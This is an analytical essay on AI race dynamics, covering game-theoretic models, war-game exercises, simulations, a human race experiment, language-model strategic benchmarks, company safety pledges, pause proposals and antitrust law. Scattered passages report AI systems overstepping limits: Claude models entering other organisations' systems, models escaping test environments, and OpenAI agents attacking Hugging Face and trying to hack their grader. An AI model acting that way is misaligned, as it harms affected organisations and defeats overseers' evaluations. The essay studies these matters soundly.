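The disclosure lag is probably the easiest of the missing quantities to measure, because companies know when a model first reached a given level internally and when they released it. An evaluator with access could compile those dates. The harm a rival's progress does to a firm's profits, β, might be estimated from how customers and revenue shift after a competitor's release. The value of a head start, which Gan had to fit to an assumed speed, could be estimated from the same kind of data.

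The rate of safety progress, g, is harder to measure because the model compares safety and capability on a single scale, and no such scale exists. Researchers can count the dangerous tasks an AI system can do, or the attacks its safeguards withstand, but nobody knows how to convert these counts into the highest capability that would be safe today. Enmity, decisiveness and trust have no accepted measures for AI developers either.

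The hazard matters most, because both of Fudenberg and Koh's cut-offs are levels of it, and there is no record of past disasters from which to estimate it. Gan's high case of 75 percent is a judgment by forecasters. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, though their questions weren't specifically about a takeoff at full speed. This gap is wide enough to change the result, because below about 11.8 percent, Gan's three labs don't race at the speed the paper assumes, whatever the value of the prize contest.

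## Experiments, simulations and exercises on AI races

Researchers cannot rerun the real AI race under different rules, so they study small artificial ones. They have asked people to role-play governments and companies, simulated populations of developers, paid participants to play a race game online, and given language models strategic dilemmas.

### Role-playing the race

In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, four teams play two governments, the United States and China, and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, from treaties to cyberattacks, and divides its research effort between branches of a technology tree. It can keep either choice secret, and all teams commit before seeing what the others have done. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for budget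 and for soft, military and cyber power. Most games end with someone deploying AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine, and a final dice roll determines whether it is safe.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by the facilitators Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox, reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It reports that "few" games included an agreement to slow down or to build the final system jointly, but gives no exact count. After such an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated.

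When players did cooperate, it was usually because a government had forced them to, by nationalising a company or drawing it into a public-private partnership. The facilitators think the best prospects come from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and then signing treaties with strict verification. Pausing before reaching the most advanced systems also often led to better endings.

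No team delayed deployment over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk. If anything, this selection should have made the players more cautious than real executives. However, the last turn of a game encourages risk-taking because players don't have to live with the result.

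Some of the other findings depend heavily on the game's rules. The designers made the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually fell behind. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the moves and drew the lessons, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these biases. No comparison group played the same game without verification, so the exercises can't show how much verification contributed to the better endings.

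These games may be most useful for revealing moves that the formal models leave out. In quite a few of them, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) or research secrets was among the most common events. Agreements tended to collapse when the US presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, though this partly reflects how the players imagined a Republican president.

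### Simulated populations

Evolutionary simulations replace the players with simple programs. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the basic version, in which about 100 simulated developers meet in pairs and race for a large prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and takes precautions that reduce its payoff. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed, s, but loses everything with probability p.

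Nobody in the simulation works out the best strategy. Instead, each developer compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly success attracts imitators. If the two earn the same, the chance of copying is one half, and it approaches certainty as the gap grows. Developers also occasionally switch at random. The result is the share of time that the population spends on each strategy.

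Suppose the race is short, so the prize matters far more than any earnings along the way. If two safe developers earn ½ each per round on average, two unsafe ones earn (1 − p)s/2 each, because they finish s times as fast but lose everything with probability p. An unsafe developer facing a safe one doesn't have to share the prize, so it earns (1 − p)s on average, while the safe one gets nothing.

Developers are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when ½ > (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s. But safety spreads by imitation only if it earns more on average against an equal mix of safe and unsafe opponents, which requires ½ > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or p > 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 50 percent faster, the thresholds for p are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between these values, the population becomes unsafe even though its members would earn more if they were all safe.

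When the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, Han and colleagues consider unsafe development the better outcome and warn against regulating it. This conclusion depends on counting only the developers' payoffs, which a disaster can at most wipe out. If they also counted harm to the public, a 30 percent chance of disaster would be much harder to defend.

Several follow-up papers add incentives. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, safe developers can slow down unsafe rivals by giving up some of their own speed. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, suggests real-world equivalents, such as refusing to share progress with an offender or publicizing its conduct so that it struggles to recruit. These penalties reduce unsafe development between the two thresholds,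 and can do so even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. They do harm when the risk is low and they slow the offender a lot but the punisher only a little, because they then suppress risk-taking that the model counts as beneficial.

Safe developers can also reward each other with extra speed, such as by sharing knowledge or staff. This helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. For example, a reward that adds 3 to the recipient's speed and slows the giver by 1.5 lowers the upper threshold from 78 to 44 percent for developers who give such rewards. Developers who accept rewards without giving any do better still, so givers remain rare, but the givers help safe behaviour spread. Han and colleagues think rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, since they don't suppress risk-taking when the risk is low. These rewards would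 not help with pacing, because they work by making careful developers faster.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, finds that voluntary agreements work well. Two developers can pledge to each other to be safe, and only those who break a pledge face a penalty. At low risk, most developers refuse to pledge and race openly. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge as long as the other side has also pledged, and punish those who break theirs. At high risk, developers are safe without any pledge. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes violators instead.

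The agreements work less well when the punisher loses more by punishing. If it loses only 0.3 for taking 1 off a cheat's speed, there are few cheats, but if it loses 1, some developers start to make pledges and break them. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. The two results are compatible because here the other developer notices a breach by the next round and responds.

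These simulations are theory, since their results follow from their assumptions. Real frontier developers are few, know each other well and don't choose strategies by copying whoever earned more last time. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, adds that they focus on winner-takes-all races and neglect the social setting in which companies work.

### People playing a race game

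Han and Elias Fernández Domingos later tested a version of the race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and based their main analysis on 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

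Winners could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Two players who were always unsafe would earn about 27 points each on average with a 60 percent maximum and about 7 with a 90 percent maximum, compared with 59 for two who were always safe.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found no difference, and participants in both groups often chose to be unsafe. The theory does predict a difference. Among the strategies they considered, starting safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium at 90 percent, while starting unsafe is favoured at 60 percent. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour. The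 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, did differ from the others, apparently because its members were more often unsafe, but a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. A player's odds of choosing unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This result comes from an exploratory analysis made after the planned tests had failed, so it needs repeating on new data. It is plausible, though, because people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also tend to match what the other player did.

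The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, players who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe choice mainly when both sides had just made safe ones, and this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to make another. Fear of falling behind may drive some unsafe choices, but this experiment doesn't establish that it is the main cause.

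The experiment also gives a rough test of the simulations. They matched people's behaviour best with β at 0.01. At that value, a strategy earning 10 points more than another has only a 52 percent chance of being copied. A match between the simulated population and the participants' overall choices may therefore be only weak evidence of how the participants made them.

Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. Participants also had no way to make an agreement. The stakes were small, 44 percent of the analysed participants were from South Africa, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. By contrast, a company board deciding whether to delay a product faces lawyers, investors and regulators, and its mistakes may harm people outside the company.

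Direct experiments on technology races are rare. Fernández Domingos and Han point to one close predecessor, a repeated patent-race experiment published by Daniel Zizzo in 2002. More evidence comes from experiments on contests in general, where people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward, although the effect varies with the rules and the players.

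### Language models in strategic dilemmas

*GT-HarmBench* tests what AI models do in such situations. Its scenarios are based on 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks. The language model GPT-5.1 turned the entries with a strategic element into short stories, then filtered out those that were unrealistic or did not fit the intended game. This left 1,535 scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 317 stag hunts and 379 games of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but the worst outcome comes if neither does. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

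Each model chose once, without communicating, and played against a copy of itself. Across 15 models, the pairs reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of scenarios on average, but this rate varied greatly between models.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% | 63% |
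| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% | 61% |

In theory, cooperation should be easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash did cooperate more often in the stag hunt, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. They seem to have been responding to something other than the payoffs, and the wording of the stories is a likely cause. When the developers removed the stories and showed the models only the numbers, they chose the selfish option in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas on average.

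This sensitivity is a problem for using language models as stand-ins for officials in a simulated AI race, because the result could depend on how the designer describes the race. The scores are also weak evidence of how humans would choose. They are more directly relevant if governments or companies let AI models advise on such decisions or negotiate for them. In that case, it would also matter which models interact. When different models played each other, the rate of good outcomes was 6 points lower on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

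The developers also tested five remedies on six of the models by describing each one in the scenario. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best, raising the rate of good outcomes by 31 points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, contracts made outcomes worse. The share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6 to 38 percent, because models on both sides often pressed ahead, expecting the other to yield. The mediator's success may partly reflect language models' training to follow instructions, and a mediator could not count on a rival government to follow its recommendations.

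## Voluntary safety promises, from Seoul in 2024 to the White House in 2026

In the simulations by Han and colleagues, voluntary pledges reduced unsafe development when the other developer could detect a breach and punish the offender. Since 2023, AI companies have made several rounds of voluntary commitments to governments. These are public safety promises with no legal penalty written into them, and most include neither an agreed way to detect a breach nor any other penalty for one.

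### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, during an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and one Chinese company, Zhipu. Four more joined by February 2025: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax.

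Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it planned to stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company would also publish a safety framework showing how it was meeting these commitments before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

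The text names no one to check compliance. Each company writes its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one. It can withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. It only has to explain how outsiders are involved in scrutiny, "if at all". It may also change its approach as the science develops, provided it publishes its reasons.

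### How many published a framework

By September 2024, only four companies had published a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Anthropic published in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic in July 2024. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Eight more companies had published in about six months, so the deadline probably had some effect, though some might have published anyway.

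That left eight of the twenty signatories. On the running list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six have no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026.

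The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reviewed the original sixteen signatories in February 2025 and found that most of them, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against risk-management standards drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks may be natural in a field this young. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with practices already in use.

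Stelling and colleagues also found many of the commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. This is a worse problem for coordination than a low score, because rivals can rely on even a modest promise if they can check it, but have little reason to hold back in return for an ambitious one that nobody can check.

### Grading the 2023 promises to the White House

Researchers have looked more closely at an earlier set of promises, the eight commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies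 on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

Companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple did worst with 13. Average scores varied much more from one promise to another.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
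|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 100% |
| Help people recognise AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Share safety information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |
| Share safety information with governments | 12.5% |

Every company reports what its models can do, though Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this anyway. The 92 percent is partly a result of the scoring method, because companies that make no images or audio got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent. For the protection of weights, the paper's abstract gives 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9 percent. Only the lower figure fits the paper's statement that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.

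A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as conduct. But the grading was generous in one way, since companies kept their points for a helpful step even if they also did something that worked against it.

The study can't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the second group 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies that signed first were partly promising to do what they already did. Measuring the effect of the promises would require a record of each company's practices before it signed. Wang and colleagues propose a smaller step, a public report six months after signing that describes what the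 company did to meet each promise.

### The 2026 safety index

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's, no company scored above C−.

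Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers are known for similar concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The letter grades are therefore best read as the opinion of a panel that is well informed but worried about AI risk.

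The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. Some had made the pledge depend on what their competitors do. This finding matters more for coordination and depends less on the reviewers' standards.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, ties such a condition to levels of dangerous capability. The company says it won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

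In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of how it manages its most serious risks.

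Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and five of them date from February 2026 or later. The safety index asks Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0, released in February 2026. In June 2026, Anthropic offered a joint pause, under which it would show more restraint if its rivals did too. OpenAI's clause also depends on rivals, but it lets OpenAI show less restraint if they are careless.

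In the Seoul text, companies promise not to deploy a model whose risks they can't control, with no exception for what rivals do, such as deploying a more dangerous model first. But it also lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, so a company can add such an exception later and argue that it is still keeping its promise.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates a respectable argument for these clauses. Suppose companies A and B each get a monthly payoff of 3 if both keep their safeguards and 1 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. At the start of a year, B decides whether to keep its safeguards for that year. If A has promised to keep its own whatever happens, B gets 4 × 12 = 48 by dropping them and 3 × 12 = 36 by keeping them, so it drops them.

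Now suppose A's promise has a rival clause, and A needs m months to notice what B has done and respond. B gets 4 for each of those months and 1 for each month after that, for a total of 4m + (12 − m), or 12 + 3m. This is less than 36, so the clause deters B, as long as A can respond in under eight months. The threat is credible because A gains by carrying it out, getting 1 a month instead of 0. The delay m plays the same role as the disclosure lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

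A clause like this depends on what a company believes about its rivals, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose five developers have such a clause, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of releasing a model whose safeguards another developer judges inadequate, fairly or not. The chance that nobody triggers a clause in a year is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. Over two years it is 35 percent. These numbers are invented, but the chance of a trigger rises with every company that joins. The first company to relax its safeguards may also give the others grounds to relax theirs.

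OpenAI's fourth condition would help to stop such a slide. If A may only relax to a level that is still stricter than B's, and B has the same rule about A, neither can undercut the other. But this does not protect against a third developer that has made no such promise and releases a powerful model with almost no safeguards. A and B could then both relax until they were only slightly stricter than the third developer, and the least careful company at the frontier would have set the standard for everyone. The threat that A and B will relax need not deter that company, since it never had much interest in its rivals' safeguards. This scenario is plausible, given that three of nine companies failed the safety index.

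The condition also weakens the deterrent, because a rival that expects OpenAI to relax its safeguards only slightly has less to lose by provoking it. A clause that is good at preventing a slide in safeguards is therefore probably a weak deterrent. OpenAI also decides whether its own conditions have been met, and "comparable safeguards" is vague enough that another company might not know which release would trigger the clause. An agreed list of minimum safeguards, with someone other than the competitors judging whether a company has them, would keep more of the deterrent and remove much of the danger from mistakes.

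### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed at Seoul, did not sign the accord, and neither did any European or Chinese company. The name comes from an executive order issued the same day directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

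Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. The risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
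2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The language about breaking into systems came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

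The accord creates no new legal duty, though it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

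The accord has stronger checks than the Seoul commitments, adding an external auditor and a board committee. But it does less to stop a risky release, because none of its four layers sets an unacceptable level of risk or requires a company to withhold a model.

The government has followed up faster than it did on earlier promises. Its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force began with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December, it met the six companies and agreed on dates, which the accord had lacked.

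By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House used softer wording for the last layer, saying the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises remain voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

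The dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to judge whether the audit is any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" here and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who can do the work, but her question is fair because each company picks its own auditor.

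A more basic limit is that, under the accord's fourth layer, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. That may well improve safety inside the company. But a competitor deciding whether it can be careful without falling behind never sees the report, so the audits don't yet let rivals verify each other's safety practices. Publishing even a short conclusion from each audit, with the sensitive details removed, would help.

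Secrecy has already caused a dispute over another voluntary scheme, in which the government reviews frontier models under an executive order of 2 June 2026. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish the scheme's terms, which the administration had kept confidential.

### The case for and against voluntary promises

Voluntary promises are quick. Twelve companies had published frameworks within ten months of the Seoul summit, and the White House accord had dates attached nine weeks after it was signed. Promises can also spread to countries where a law would not apply. A group of Chinese companies has made domestic commitments very similar to Seoul's, including testing for severe threats and being open about what their models can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought this could help companies around the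 world converge on the same practices.

Companies can also use voluntary promises to try out different methods before a legislature mandates one. The frameworks vary a lot, but that helps companies learn only if they then copy what works. By late 2025 they had apparently done little copying, since the median score was 18 percent and a company could have reached 54 percent by copying others.

Perhaps the best argument for voluntary promises is that later laws can build on them. California and the European Union now have rules for frontier developers, and OpenAI responds to them by applying relevant parts of the framework it first wrote voluntarily. Law may also account for some of the recent improvement in voluntary frameworks, since the safety index found that five American developers published fuller ones as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

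But companies have often failed to do what they promised. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Seoul commitments, made a month later, had no stronger means of enforcement.

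Unkept promises can be worse than none because they still improve a company's reputation, and Wang and colleagues warn that they can create the illusion of significant action. They may also take the place of a law. When the White House announced the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

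It is unclear how far the accord has delayed legislation. Nine weeks after the signing, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

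None of the scores measures whether companies would keep the promise that matters most for coordination, which is to hold back a model they can't make safe. Testing this would require a case in which a model crossed a company's own threshold, the safeguards fell short and a competitor was about to release something similar. The closest evidence so far is discouraging. Before any such case became public, several of the companies that score best on everything else retreated from pause pledges, deciding that they did not want to be bound to stop alone.

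## The 2026 proposals to slow development together, and competition law

By mid-2026, several leading companies had backed away from promises to stop development on their own. Under the proposals that followed, they would slow down together. A joint limit would address each company's fear of falling behind its competitors while it is being careful. But it would also be an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly, and such agreements are hard to defend under American competition law.

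### From the July statement to the November essay

An earlier call for a joint slowdown came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked every AI company to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no company paused, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked only that the US government support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down. According to the statement, the world lacks these tools today, and competition puts heavy pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The statement has 1,171 signatories according to its website, slightly fewer than press reports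 gave.

Many of the signatories were senior, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge matters in a stag hunt, but the statement only made public what these employees want, and a chief scientist's signature doesn't commit the company to anything.

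Amodei went further on 12 September, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading the agents. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

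He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced systems go wrong. Now he believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own and called on governments to require it of the others.
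2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Three rival leaders responded within nine hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed ninety minutes later that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

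These endorsements differed in substance. Altman said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk and Hassabis praised the essay but made no specific promise, and nobody proposed a particular speed for development.

In November, Amodei turned from an agreement between companies to a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for it. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, let others test and audit them, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI development from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, and it would pace frontier development more generally.

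The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because AI can bring great benefits. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's offer in June to join a verified pause. Amodei may have been rejecting only an indefinite halt, but rivals trying to work out what Anthropic would accept now have to interpret two different statements.

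### Pledges, pauses and joint limits

In September, the companies mostly pledged to let others monitor them. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Evaluators could make a later limit on development speed easier to check, but they don't slow a company down. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That may relieve some pressure from investors, but it doesn't limit what OpenAI trains.

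Unlike a pledge, a pause that one company imposes on itself, for instance after a security failure, actually stops work. But the company decides when to resume, and its rivals can continue in the meantime. Such a pause is therefore weak evidence that the company would accept a lasting limit alongside its competitors, or that they would follow its example.

None of the September statements created a joint limit, which would bind several companies at once. The White House accord, signed two weeks later, lets each company decide how fast to develop AI. In November, Amodei was still presenting speed limits as something for Congress to enact. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The chief executives did not publicly agree on any of these points.

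The companies may have discussed the proposals in private. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Work on safety could cover many subjects besides the speed of development, and the difference matters in law.

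### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements. If Anthropic delays a model because its own staff think it is dangerous, Section 1 does not apply. If OpenAI then delays one too, the two delays are not enough to prove an agreement, because the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by competitors is not proof by itself. However, an agreement does not have to be written down, and a court can infer one from what companies say and do.

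Once there is an agreement, courts usually apply the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se" because they almost always hurt customers. A court condemns these without considering the reasons for them. If the only three cement makers in a region agreed to halve production, they could not defend the agreement by arguing that it would conserve their quarries.

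Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a coordinated pause resembles an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw it that way would find it illegal per se.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act rests on the assumption that competition leads to better results, so a company cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition in its industry is too dangerous.

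Frontier AI developers may have a stronger case than engineers. Felstead points out that the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from these companies, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of being sued before any court has reached that conclusion. Losing defendants pay three times the damage they caused, customers can sue as a class, and state attorneys general can bring cases even if the federal government chooses not to.

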